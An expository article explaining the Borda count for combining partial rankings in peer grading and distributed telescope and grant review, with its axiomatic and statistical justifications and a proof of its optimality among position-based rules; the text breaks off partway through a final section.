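# The Borda Count for Combining Rankings in Peer Grading and Grant Review

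## Ranking many items when each reviewer sees only a few

The Borda count is a method for combining several people's rankings into one. Each person ranks some items, each place in the ranking earns a fixed number of points, and the items' total points decide the final ranking. It began as a voting method in eighteenth-century France. Researchers and observatories have since used it and closely related methods to rank hundreds or thousands of exam papers or proposals when nobody can read more than a handful of them.

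The astronomer Michael Merrifield was given three weeks to assess 113 applications for time on the European Southern Observatory's telescopes. Reading each application for fifteen minutes and scoring it for five would take a full working week, on top of his university job. In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) argued that such a load also makes the assessments less reliable, because no one can apply the same standard from the first proposal to the last. They suggested sending each applicant a few of the other applications to rank, which observatories now call distributed peer review.

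ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, reviews all but its largest proposals this way. It received a record 1,843 proposals in the round that closed in April 2026 (ALMA, 2026), and each reviewer ranks ten, according to its *Overview of Distributed Peer Review*. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2016), in *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, had in mind online courses of 50,000 students or more, with each student ranking about six classmates' exam papers. Scientific conferences still mostly rely on scores, but their reviewers also see only a small share of the submissions. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, drew 30,709 submissions in 2026 and gave each about three full reviews, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026). In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, they propose having authors sort short summaries of one another's papers, ten at a time.

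An item is anything the reviewers have to rank, such as an exam paper or a proposal. A list is the small set of items that one reviewer receives, and k is the number of items on it.

### Why ask for an order instead of marks

The obvious alternative is to average marks, but people use marking scales differently. Raman and Joachims (2014), in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, pointed out that a student may carry over an idea of what a B+ means from a previous university. The step from A to A+ also need not equal the step from C to C+. Experienced reviewers differ too. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give the example of a lenient reviewer whose scores all lie between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who never goes above 0.4. If the two review different papers, averaging mostly favors the papers given to the lenient reviewer. Rankings avoid this problem because a reviewer's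 order is the same on any scale that gives better items higher marks.

Correcting for each reviewer's scale requires enough marks to estimate it. A peer grader supplies perhaps five or ten, which Shah, Bradley and colleagues (2013), in *A Case for Ordinal Peer-evaluation in MOOCs*, considered too few, especially as graders' habits drift. John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful," as quoted by Wang and Shah.

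Marks also allow a simple kind of cheating. In a course that grades students against one another, a student gains by giving everybody a low mark. *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading in massive online open courses* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2014) gives this risk as a reason to avoid marks. Rankings prevent this because a reviewer who moves one competitor down has to move another up, but a reviewer can still put the strongest rival last.

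Some direct evidence suggests that amateurs compare better than they score. Shah and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the first, 100 workers either estimated the ages of people in photographs or picked the older person from a pair. When the researchers turned the estimates into comparisons, 17.45% were wrong, against 12.89% for workers who compared directly. In the second, 50 workers judged the areas of circles, and the error rates were 13.50% for estimates and 6.54% for direct comparisons. Judging circles is very different from grading essays, however. Wang and Shah accept that comparisons work better for quick tasks, but think the advantage disappears in work like peer review, where people spend considerable time on each item. The accuracy argument is therefore stronger for students grading in a hurry than for astronomers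 assessing proposals, while the argument that reviewers score on private scales applies to both.

Scores also allow ties, while a ranking forces the reviewer to choose. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), the organisers' analysis of the conference now called NeurIPS, covered 26,106 pairs of papers scored by the same reviewer. On each of the four criteria, more than 30% of the pairs had equal scores, and the share was even higher among the best papers, where the decisions are hardest. Making reviewers rank tied papers may reveal information that the scores hid, but some of their choices will be arbitrary.

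A ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between items are. A reviewer who ranks A above B above C submits the same ranking whether A is brilliant and the others poor, or all three are nearly equal. A ranking also doesn't show the overall quality of the list, since one of ten proposals must come last even if all ten are excellent. Shah and colleagues found that losing this information can make predictions worse. They took 7,242 marks that students had given one another on Coursera, an online course platform, and reduced them to comparisons. A standard statistical model fitted to some of those comparisons mispredicted 27.2% of the rest, while using each student's median mark mispredicted 24.1%. The model's error rate fell to 24.2% only when it also estimated how good a grader each student was.

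Wang and Shah proved that scores contain usable information beyond their order even if reviewers' scales can take any shape, which many researchers had assumed was impossible. To follow their argument, suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. A coin toss assigns one paper to each reviewer. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it leads by 0.9 to 0.1, a gap of 0.8. Otherwise it trails by 0.3 to 0.7, a gap of 0.4. The larger gap favors the better paper. This holds for any pair of scales because the better paper's leads under the two assignments (negative when it trails) add up to the sum of the two reviewers' own gaps between the papers, and both of those gaps are positive.

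Large gaps therefore deserve more trust than small ones. Wang and Shah's rule puts the higher-scoring paper first with probability (1 + w(d))/2, where d is the gap between the scores and w is any function that rises with d and stays below 1. With w(d) = d/(1 + d), the rule picks the better paper 54% of the time in this example. A method that uses only rankings does no better than 50%, because two reviewers who each rank a single paper provide no comparison. The rule is guaranteed to beat guessing, though not by any particular margin, and only a rule that uses chance can achieve this. Discarding scores therefore loses some accuracy, but hardly enough to make an exam board go back to them.

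### The Borda count: points and wins

On a list of k items, the Borda count gives k − 1 points for first place, k − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. An item's Borda score is its total points from all the lists it appears on, and the final ranking orders items from highest score to lowest.

If a reviewer ranks three items in the order A, B, C, the Borda count gives A 2 points, B 1 and C 0. These points equal each item's number of wins, where a win means one appearance of an item above another on one reviewer's list. A beats B and C, B beats C, and C has no wins. The same holds for a list of any length k, because the item in position p receives k − p points and has k − p items below it. Adding up an item's points therefore gives the same total as counting its wins.

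If each reviewer ranks six exam papers and each paper has six reviewers, a paper that comes first once, second four times and fifth once scores 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 22. This means it won 22 of its 30 comparisons with other papers. Some authors count from k, the list length, down to 1 and would give this paper 28. The extra point per list doesn't change the final order as long as every item appears on the same number of lists.

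Jean-Charles de Borda presented the method to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and his memoir *On elections by ballot* appeared in the Academy's volume for 1781. He called it "election by order of merit" and, as Barnett recounts in *The French Connection*, proved that its totals match the votes each candidate would collect in separate two-way contests. Borda argued that each step down the ballot should count the same because, if a voter says only that B lies between A and C, there is no reason to place B nearer to one than to the other.

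### What a good final ranking would be

Borda's voters each ranked every candidate. An ordering of all the items is called a complete ranking, and most voting theory assumes that ballots take this form. A reviewer who is given six items supplies a partial ranking, which orders those six and gives no information about the rest. Caragiannis (2017), in *Recent Advances in Large-Scale Peer Grading*, also notes that, unlike in an ordinary election, the organiser decides which items each person ranks, and the people ranking the items are the same people who wrote them.

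Peer grading also differs from most elections in that the items are usually assumed to have a true order by quality, which the review tries to find. This assumption is reasonable for a mathematics exam but much shakier for research proposals. Merrifield and Saari called the idea of a single ranking by merit "at worst a complete fantasy", since there is no rational basis for weighing a definitive study of quasars against one of exoplanets. In the five ALMA rounds before 2026, ALMA found that more than a quarter of proposals had received both the best possible rank and the worst from different members of their group of ten. This figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes about a real order and how much from honest differences of taste. Merrifield and Saari got around the difficulty by asking each reviewer to predict how the whole community would rank the proposals.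 The true order is then the community's consensus, which may itself be wrong about the science.

If the true order is known, a final ranking can be scored by its share of recovered pairs, meaning the share of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items that it puts in the right order. If the true order is A, B, C, D and a review produces B, A, C, D, it has recovered five pairs out of six, or 83%. A random order gets half the pairs right on average, so a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect ranking. Raman and Joachims instead count the pairs in the wrong order, which statisticians call the Kendall tau distance. Swapping two very weak proposals counts as much as swapping the last one funded with the first one rejected, so an observatory that can fund only the top fifth might reasonably want a different measure.

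Short lists limit what any method can recover with certainty. A thousand exam papers form 499,500 pairs. If a thousand students each rank six papers, each list contains 15 pairs, so the students compare at most 15,000 pairs directly, about 3% of the total. The method has to infer the rest, and some of it can't be inferred. If no list contains both the best paper and the second best, swapping those two in the true order leaves every correct list unchanged, so no method could tell which order is the real one. Caragiannis and colleagues concluded that this kind of review should aim to recover most of the true order rather than all of it.

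Calling a rule "optimal" when reviewers rank correctly is meaningful because each reviewer sees only a few items. If everyone ranked every item without mistakes, all the ballots would be identical. Any sensible rule would then return the true order, and so would copying a single ballot.

When each reviewer ranks only a few items, the combined ranking can be wrong even if every reviewer is correct. For example, suppose the true order runs from A to F, and one reviewer correctly ranks A, B and C while another correctly ranks D, E and F. C has no wins and D has two, so D finishes above C only because it was compared with weaker items. Putting each item on more lists reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, and some rules handle it better than others. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that when the lists are short but correct, the Borda count puts the most pairs in the right order, on average,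 among rules that use only the positions an item received. When reviewers make mistakes, the best rule depends on which mistakes they tend to make.

### The steps of a review

In practice the Borda count is one stage of a longer procedure, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Hand out the items. The organiser gives each reviewer k items, none of them the reviewer's own, and sends every item to the same number of reviewers. ALMA also matches proposals to reviewers' expertise and replaces any that raise a conflict of interest.
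2. Rank. Each reviewer puts the list in order from best to worst. At ALMA the reviewers can then read one another's anonymous comments and revise their rankings.
3. Count. The organiser adds up the wins and sorts the items by their scores, breaking ties at random. Sorting by average rank gives the same result if all lists have the same length and all items the same number of reviewers, because a rank of r always earns k − r points.
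4. Adjust for reviewers who are careless or have something to gain. ALMA drops each proposal's worst rank before averaging the others. Merrifield and Saari proposed a reward: applicants whose rankings agree well with the overall result see their own proposals move up a few places. The US National Science Foundation tried a Borda-like scheme based on theirs in a 2013 pilot.
5. Check the result before acting on it. Raman and Joachims compared their students' rankings with grades from the instructor and teaching assistants. At ALMA the ranked list goes to the director and then to representatives of East Asia, Europe, North America and Chile, who give the final approval.

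## What justifies the Borda count when every judge ranks every item

When every judge ranks every item, the choice of rule matters only if the judges disagree. Suppose five judges rank three items. Three submit A, B, C and two submit B, C, A. A scores 3 × 2 = 6 points, B scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C scores 2 × 1 = 2, so the Borda count puts B first.

However, three of the five judges prefer A to B, and the same three prefer A to C. This makes A a Condorcet winner, an item that beats every other item in a two-way majority vote. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda, who argued that such an item should win whenever there is one. Anyone who uses the Borda count therefore needs a reason to choose B here. There are several, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

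### The closest compromise

One approach is to look for the final ranking that lies closest to the judges' rankings. Let f be an item's place in the final ranking and r its place on one judge's ballot. Add up (f − r)² over all items and all judges, and choose the final ranking with the smallest sum. With m judges and n items, expanding the square gives

m × (sum of f² over the items) − 2 × (sum of f × R over the items) + (sum of r² over all ballots),

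where R is the total of the ranks that an item received. The first term is the same for every final ranking, because the places are always the numbers 1 to n in some order. The last term depends only on the ballots. The best final ranking is therefore the one that makes the sum of f × R as large as possible.

By the rearrangement inequality, the sum of each item's position f times its rank total R is largest when f and R rise together. Suppose an item with rank total 9 is in first place and one with total 8 is in second. They contribute 1 × 9 + 2 × 8 = 25 to the sum, and swapping them raises this to 1 × 8 + 2 × 9 = 26. Swapping any other pair in the wrong order also increases the sum, so the item with the lowest rank total comes first. This is the Borda order, because a rank of r among n items earns n − r points, and a lower rank total therefore gives a higher Borda score.

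In the five-judge example, the rank totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C. The Borda order B, A, C has a squared distance of 10 from the ballots, compared with 12 for the order A, B, C. Cook and Seiford (1982), in *On the Borda-Kendall Consensus Method for Priority Ranking Problems*, proved that the Borda count and minimizing squared distance give the same result as long as ties are not allowed. With ties, the first term of the expansion is no longer constant. If A and B share first place and each takes the rank 1.5, the squared distance drops to 8.5, lower than for any strict order.

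This argument doesn't assume a true order, only that the organiser wants a ranking close to the judges' rankings, but it does depend on squaring the distances. Without squaring, A, B, C has a total of 8 and B, A, C has 10, so A wins. Squaring makes a two-place disagreement count four times as much as a one-place disagreement, and two judges put A two places below first. Squaring is reasonable if the organiser wants to avoid badly contradicting any judge, but less reasonable if extreme ranks often come from judges who misread the item.

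### Young's axioms and Saari's symmetries

Peyton Young, a mathematician and economist, took another route in 1974. He listed properties that a rule for choosing winners should have, and proved that only the Borda count has all of them. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, name the four axioms, which in words are these:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all items alike, so renaming the items simply renames the winners.
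- Consistency: if two separate groups of judges have one or more winners in common, those items are the winners when the groups combine.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one judge, that judge's first choice wins.
- Cancellation: if, for every pair of items, as many judges prefer the first as prefer the second, all the items tie.

Neutrality and faithfulness are hard to object to. The argument depends mostly on consistency, which Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, calls "a very strong condition". Young showed in 1975 that consistency, together with equal treatment of judges and of items, leaves only rules that give a fixed number of points for each place. For three items, cancellation then fixes the points. Suppose first place earns 1 point, second place s points and last place 0. If one judge submits A, B, C and another submits C, B, A, the judges split evenly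 on every pair, so all three items must tie. A and C each have 1 point and B has 2s, so s must be one half, which gives the equal steps of the Borda count.

The axioms also determine the winner in the five-judge example directly. Suppose six more judges join, two for each of the orders C, B, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B. Among these six, each item comes first twice, second twice and last twice, and nothing distinguishes one item from another, so the three items tie. By consistency, adding these judges can't change the winner. The two C, B, A ballots cancel two of the A, B, C ballots, and the two A, C, B ballots cancel both of the B, C, A ballots. That leaves one ballot for A, B, C and two for B, A, C. B clearly wins among those three, so B must also win among the original five.

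Donald Saari, Merrifield's co-author on the telescope scheme, has long used this kind of symmetry to defend the Borda count. In his view, a ballot and its exact reverse should cancel. So should a balanced cycle of ballots, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, in which each item takes each place once. Ranking items by their number of first places fails on reversed ballots. Given A, B, C and C, B, A, it puts B last, even though the two ballots should cancel. Pairwise majority voting handles reversed ballots correctly but fails on the cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The Borda count gives a tie in both cases.

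Young's theorem concerns only who wins, but a review needs a complete ranking. *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (Nitzan and Rubinstein, 1981) proves the corresponding result for complete rankings. It replaces faithfulness with monotonicity, which roughly means that moving an item up on a ballot can't hurt it. The theorem also covers judges whose comparisons are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

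### Arrow's independence condition and Maskin's weaker version

The Borda count violates a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the final order of A and B depend only on how each judge orders A and B, regardless of where the judges place C. Arrow proved that with three or more items, no ranking rule can meet this condition, work for every possible set of ballots, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one judge a dictator.

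The condition is appealing because it prevents one candidate from spoiling another's chances. Maskin illustrates this with invented figures for the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, Trump has the most first places because Rubio takes votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

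Maskin thinks Arrow's condition is stronger than it needs to be. A judge who ranks B, C, A has probably expressed a stronger preference for B over A than one who ranks B, A, C. This follows if an outside observer, before knowing anything about the items, regards every assignment of qualities to them as equally likely. For example, if a judge values three items at independent random numbers between 0 and 1, neighbors in the ranking differ by a quarter on average, while the top and bottom items differ by a half. The number of items between A and B is therefore evidence of how strongly the judge prefers one to the other, but Arrow's condition prevents a ranking method from using it.

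Under Maskin's modified condition, the final order of A and B may depend only on how each judge orders them and how many items the judge places between them. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition and several others. The rule must work for all ballots, treat judges alike and items alike, and respond when an item rises on a ballot. Small changes in the ballots must not change the result abruptly. Finally, if several groups of judges reach the same complete ranking without ties, the top item must stay on top when the groups combine. This last requirement is much weaker than Young's consistency, and nearly every voting method in use satisfies it.

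Part of the proof applies to the five-judge example. Suppose judges use only three orders: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

1. If each order has a third of the judges, A and B must tie. If A finished above B, then renaming A as B, B as C and C as A would put B above C. The ballots would be the same as before, apart from which judge submitted which. Renaming once more would put C above A, and the result would be a circle instead of a ranking. The same reasoning excludes B above A.
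2. A, B, C and C, A, B both place A directly above B. Under the modified condition, judges can switch between these two orders without affecting A against B. So A and B tie whenever exactly a third of the judges submit B, C, A.
3. If more than a third submit B, C, A, then B finishes above A. If fewer do, A finishes above B.

In the example, two of the five judges (40%) submit B, C, A, so B finishes first. Maskin points out that Arrow's original condition has the same effect on these ballots, because every judge who prefers B to A also puts C between them. A supporter of A therefore can't appeal to Arrow without giving up one of the other requirements.

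Maskin's theorem assumes a continuous mass of judges, which no review has. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to a finite number of judges by adding an axiom that limits how sensitive the rule can be to a small change in the ballots. The modified independence condition alone does not single out the Borda count. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies other rules that satisfy it, including a rule for three items that meets all of Maskin's requirements except the one about combining groups.

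The weak assumption is that the observer knows nothing about the items. If C is a slightly worse copy of B, a judge who likes B will place C just below it, so C's position between B and A reveals little about how much the judge dislikes A.

### Ballots as mistaken readings of a true order

Condorcet justified voting by assuming that the items have a true order. In his model, a judge compares every pair of items and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. If the comparisons form a cycle, the judge starts again. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call this model somewhat unrealistic, but researchers use it widely because a single number, p, controls how noisy the ballots are.

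Under this model, each disagreement between a ballot and the true order makes the ballot less likely by a factor of (1 − p)/p. The most likely true order therefore has the fewest disagreements, counted over all pairs of items and all judges. The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, chooses this order. Condorcet had worked out the cases of two and three items, and Young later showed that Kemeny's rule gives the solution for any number of items.

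The table applies the model to the five-judge example. It treats all six true orders as equally likely before anyone votes.

| True order | Disagreements with the five ballots | Probability if p = 0.55 | Probability if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 29.4% | 61.1% |
| B, A, C | 5 | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| B, C, A | 6 | 19.7% | 11.2% |
| A, C, B | 9 | 10.8% | 0.9% |
| C, A, B | 10 | 8.8% | 0.4% |
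| C, B, A | 11 | 7.2% | 0.2% |

A, B, C is the most likely order in both cases, so the Kemeny rule always agrees with the majority here. But the most likely order does not always start with the item most likely to be best. When p = 0.55, the two orders that start with B have a combined probability of 43.8%, compared with 40.2% for the two that start with A. When p = 0.7, A is ahead, with 62.0% to B's 37.4%. A overtakes B at a p of about 0.59.

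Condorcet believed that the majority winner was the item most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that this isn't always true, and that the Borda winner is the better estimate when p is close to one half. He returned to the subject in *Optimal Voting Rules* (1995). According to Elkind and Shah, the 1988 analysis of the likeliest winner appears to be flawed because it seems to keep circular ballots that the model should discard. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, gave a proper proof of the conclusion about the Borda count.

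The proof uses the fact that when p is close to one half, each disagreement with a judge lowers a possible true order's probability only slightly, and the probability falls almost linearly with the number of disagreements. The probability that A is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders with A on top. Across those orders, every pair that excludes A appears equally often each way round, so disagreements over such pairs add up to the same total whichever item is on top. Only the judges' comparisons of A with other items therefore affect A's chance of being best, and the item with the fewest losses is the most likely to be best. That item also has the most wins, so it is the Borda winner.

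How close p must be to one half depends on the number of judges. If fifty judges split 30 to 20 in the same way as the five, B is more likely to be the best item only when p is below about 0.51, because a 30 to 20 majority for A is stronger evidence than a 3 to 2 majority. The statistical argument for using the Borda count to find the best item therefore applies to small panels of unreliable judges. Procaccia and colleagues consider this the situation that matters, since almost any reasonable method succeeds when judges are accurate. In their experiments, the Borda count also did well when the noise was more moderate.

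They extended the result in a way that suits funding decisions. A funder who wants to identify the ten best proposals, in any order, should take the ten with the highest Borda scores if the ballots are noisy enough. If the order matters too, the best method depends on how many of the top places must be in the right order. It coincides with the Borda count for first place alone, with the Kemeny rule for the whole ranking, and with a sequence of other rules in between.

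The Kemeny rule is also hard to compute for large numbers of items, and the Borda count is often a close substitute. For each item, one can find the lowest total of disagreements for any order that puts it first, which is 4 for A and 5 for B in the example. Elkind and Shah simulated elections under Condorcet's model with five or seven judges and five or seven items. On average, the Borda winner's total was within a percent or two of the lowest possible, although in the worst case it can be four times as high.

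All this assumes that every comparison is equally difficult, which is doubtful. Most judges will find it easier to tell the best item from the worst than from the second best. In *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, Mohamed Drissi and Michel Truchon let the chance of a correct comparison vary. The likeliest ranking may then differ from Kemeny's, and may not begin with the Condorcet winner.

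In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) started with familiar voting rules and asked whether any pattern of mistakes would make each rule the best estimate, provided that judges make their mistakes independently and in the same way. For the Borda count, one such pattern is that a ballot becomes twice as likely for each place higher it ranks the truly best item. Multiplying over the five judges gives A a weight of 2⁶ = 64, B a weight of 2⁷ = 128 and C a weight of 2² = 4. The exponents are the Borda scores, so the item with the highest score is always the most likely winner.

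The same construction works for every rule that assigns points to places, including one that counts only first places, so it gives no special support to Borda's points. It does rule out some competitors, because Conitzer and Sandholm proved that no such pattern exists for several rules based on two-way votes, such as Copeland's, which ranks items by majority contests won minus contests lost. In their examples, two groups of judges produce the same ranking but the combined group produces a different winner, which should not happen when estimating a fixed truth from independent ballots. Young's consistency axiom thus has a statistical counterpart, although the Kemeny rule also passes this test when the goal is to estimate the whole ranking.

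### Condorcet's objection

None of these arguments changes the fact that three of the five judges prefer A. A supporter of Condorcet can add that everyone would accept A as the winner if C had never entered. The usual reply is that two judges put A last, while nobody puts B below second. Merrifield and Saari chose the Borda count for telescope time for this reason, saying that it reflects "the broad consensus of the community" and not just a simple majority.

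A sharper reply uses the six extra judges from the symmetry argument. By themselves they produce a three-way tie, but once they join, B beats A by 6 votes to 5 and becomes the Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978, as Goto and Nakada report, that no rule can both satisfy consistency and always choose the Condorcet winner. Condorcet's side can answer that four of the six new judges prefer B to A, and that under Condorcet's model each of those comparisons is evidence, so it isn't strange for four votes against two to overturn a majority of three to two. The two sides differ mainly on whether a balanced cycle contains no information or information that points in a circle.

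The conflict has limits. A Condorcet winner gets more than half of the votes against each other item, so its Borda score is above average and it can't finish last. By the same reasoning, an item that loses every majority contest can't finish first. Goto and Nakada cite a result of Okamoto and Sakai that the Borda count is the only points rule with this second guarantee. Van Newenhizen (1992) proved in *The Borda Method Is Most Likely to Respect the Condorcet Principle* that it is also the points rule most likely to put a Condorcet winner first if all possible combinations of ballots are equally likely. Real ballots are not spread so evenly, but no other points rule is obviously better for an organiser who is worried about majorities.

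Some rules use Borda scores and still always find the Condorcet winner. The Baldwin rule removes the item with the lowest score, recounts the ballots without it and repeats. The Nanson rule in each round removes every item whose score is average or lower. In the example, both rules eliminate C, and A then beats B by 3 to 2. The University of Melbourne has used these rules, and so did Marquette, Michigan, until they were repealed in 1933 because the count was complex and costly. Both rules violate consistency, as the 1978 theorem implies.

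A further objection, which the recount illustrates, is that adding or removing one item can reverse the order of two others. B leads A by 7 to 6 when C is included, but A leads B by 3 to 2 when C is removed. All five judges rank C below B, so C could not have won, yet including it gave B two extra points relative to A. Maskin argues that the Borda count is free of spoilers, but only in the narrower sense that moving an item from the bottom of some ballots to the top can't reverse the order of two others. Here, C changes the result because two judges rank it between B and A. If all the judges put C last, A would lead by 8 to 7, and B takes the lead only when two judges move C above A.

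Under the Borda count, the difference between the points a judge gives two items depends on how many other items the judge ranks between them. Borda's defenders regard this as useful information about how far apart the judge places the two. This argument is less convincing when applicants choose what to submit, since someone with a strong proposal could also enter a weaker version of it to earn the strong one extra points. Reviewers who want to hold back a rival can also rank weaker proposals above it. If an applicant withdraws after the judges have voted, a recount may change who gets funded, so the organiser should decide in advance whether to hold one.

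An organiser who can't settle these disputes in principle can compare rules on the actual ballots. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the judges at random into two halves, applying each candidate rule to both halves, and choosing the rule whose two rankings agree best on average over many splits. This doesn't require a true order or a theory of how judges make mistakes. The proposal responds to disagreement between real panels, such as those at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021. Each time, two separate panels reviewed the same papers and disagreed about more than half of the accepted ones. A rule can be stable and still be wrong, for example if most judges share a prejudice. But in simulations with a known true order, the procedure picked the rule that gave the most likely estimate of that order.

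## Why Borda is the best rule of its class when short rankings are correct

The previous section dealt with judges who rank every item and disagree. When each reviewer ranks only a few items, the choice of rule matters even if every ranking is correct, because an item's positions depend partly on which other items it was ranked against. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, under some strong assumptions, no rule that uses only these positions does better than Borda.

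### Rules that use only an item's positions

An item's rank record is the set of positions it received from its reviewers, regardless of which reviewer gave which rank. A paper that came first once, second four times and fifth once has the record (1,2,2,2,2,5). A type-ordering rule (a "type" is a rank record) orders all possible records from best to worst, then ranks the items by their records. If two items have the same record, the rule breaks the tie at random.

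This class of rules is very large. With six items on each list and six lists for each item, there are 462 possible records, and with ten of each there are 92,378. A type-ordering rule may put the 462 records in any order, and the number of possible orders has more than a thousand digits. The class includes every system that gives points for places, as well as ranking by median position, ranking by the number of first places, and ALMA's practice of dropping the worst rank before averaging the others.

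The Borda count makes little use of this freedom. For k = 6 it has only 31 possible scores, from 0 to 30 wins, and it treats all records with the same score alike, which seems to waste information. The record (1,1,1,2,5,6) has 20 wins and (2,2,2,3,3,3) has 21, so the Borda count ranks the steady record above the erratic one. But as Caragiannis and colleagues point out, the erratic record could belong to an excellent paper that two reviewers misjudged, and the steady one to a paper just above average. It is also not obvious why (1,2,2,2,2,5) and (2,2,2,2,3,3), which both have 22 wins, should tie.

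### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem has four assumptions:

- The pool of items is unlimited.
- The organiser fills the lists at random. Every list has k items and every item appears on k lists.
- Every reviewer ranks the list correctly.
- The final ranking comes from a type-ordering rule.

Under these assumptions, no type-ordering rule recovers a larger expected share of pairs than the Borda count. This holds for every list length k and every way of breaking ties between items with equal scores.

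Borda also remains the best rule of its class if some pairs matter more than others. An organiser might count only the pairs that include an item from the true top 10%, or ignore pairs of items whose true positions are less than 5% apart. The weight of a pair can depend in any way on the two items' true positions, as long as it is never negative. An observatory that cares mainly about the top of the ranking therefore has no reason to choose a different rule from this class.

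The theorem assumes nothing about how much better one item is than another. It describes each item by its position x in the true order, where x is the share of the pool that is better. The best item has x = 0 and the worst has x = 1. These positions are evenly spread between 0 and 1 by definition, even if most items are nearly equal in quality.

The authors admit that their least realistic assumption is that reviewers are correct. They have in mind an exam after which the instructor publishes solutions and detailed grading instructions, and they treat this as an extreme case.

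The theorem also concerns a different goal from that of Condorcet's model, which is used to find the most likely true order. *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation* (Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2016) notes that rules designed to come as close as possible to the true order on average are generally not maximum-likelihood rules, which pick the order most likely to have produced the ballots. When every reviewer ranks correctly, an order that contradicts even one reviewer's list can't be the true one, yet in a large exam the Borda count will almost always produce such an order.

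### The proof

The proof compares two items and two records and asks which item is more likely to have which record.

1. Take an item at position x. Each of its companions on a list is a random draw from the pool, so it is better with probability x and worse with probability 1 − x. The item comes r-th if r − 1 of its k − 1 companions are better and the other k − r are worse. The probability of this is xʳ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵏ⁻ʳ, multiplied by the number of ways to choose which companions are the better ones.

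2. To get the probability of a whole record, multiply these probabilities over the k lists. The powers of x add up to the item's total number of losses, l, and the powers of 1 − x add up to its total number of wins, w. The probability of the record is therefore

   M × xˡ × (1 − x)ʷ.

The factor M is the number of ways the record can come about, counting each combination of which reviewer gave which rank and which companions were better. M depends on the record but not on x.

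3. Now take a better item at position x and a worse one at position y, so that x is less than y. Suppose one of them has a record with w wins and the other a record with v wins. In an unlimited pool the two items have no chance of meeting on a list, so their records are independent and their probabilities multiply. Divide the probability that the better item has the w-win record by the probability that the worse item has it. Each record's M appears once above the line and once below, so both cancel, leaving

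   ( y(1 − x) / x(1 − y) )ʷ⁻ᵛ.

4. Because y is greater than x and 1 − x is greater than 1 − y, the fraction in brackets is greater than 1. The whole expression is therefore greater than 1 if w is greater than v, equal to 1 if they are equal, and less than 1 if w is smaller. Whatever the two positions are, the record with more wins is more likely to belong to the better item.

5. Add this up over all possible pairs of positions, multiplying each by its weight. Since the comparison favors the same record at every pair of positions, the total favors it too. For any two records, a rule therefore does best to put the one with more wins first, and if they have equal wins, the order makes no difference.

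6. The Borda count does this for all pairs of records at once, so no other order of the records can score higher.

The last step is easy only because the preferences between records depend on a single number for each record. If record S should go above T, T above U, and U above S, no order could satisfy all three preferences. The organiser would then have to find the best compromise order for hundreds of records, which is computationally hard in general. Such cycles can appear when reviewers make mistakes.

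The steady and erratic records show how the cancelling works. For the erratic record, (1,1,1,2,5,6), M is 3,000 and the probability of the record is 3,000 × x¹⁰(1 − x)²⁰. For the steady record, (2,2,2,3,3,3), M is 2,500,000 and the probability is 2,500,000 × x⁹(1 − x)²¹. The erratic record is much rarer, but this is equally true of strong and weak papers, so its rarity is not evidence of which paper is better. Only the steady record's one extra win matters. If one of the two papers is at 20% from the top and the other at 40%, the fraction in brackets is (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.6), or about 2.7, so the paper with the steady record is the better one with a probability of 73%.

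The theorem assumes that every reviewer is correct, so the erratic record can't be a sign of careless reviewing. A paper that comes fifth and sixth on two lists was ranked against strong papers there, and its three first places may owe just as much to weak competition. For the same reason, dropping an item's worst rank can't improve the expected result when reviewers are correct.

### Wins as coin tosses

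The formula M × xˡ(1 − x)ʷ has the form of a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of heads in a series of tosses of the same biased coin. Here, each toss is a comparison between the item and another item on the same list, which the item wins with probability 1 − x. An item on k lists is compared with k − 1 other items on each, so there are k(k − 1) comparisons, or 30 for k = 6.

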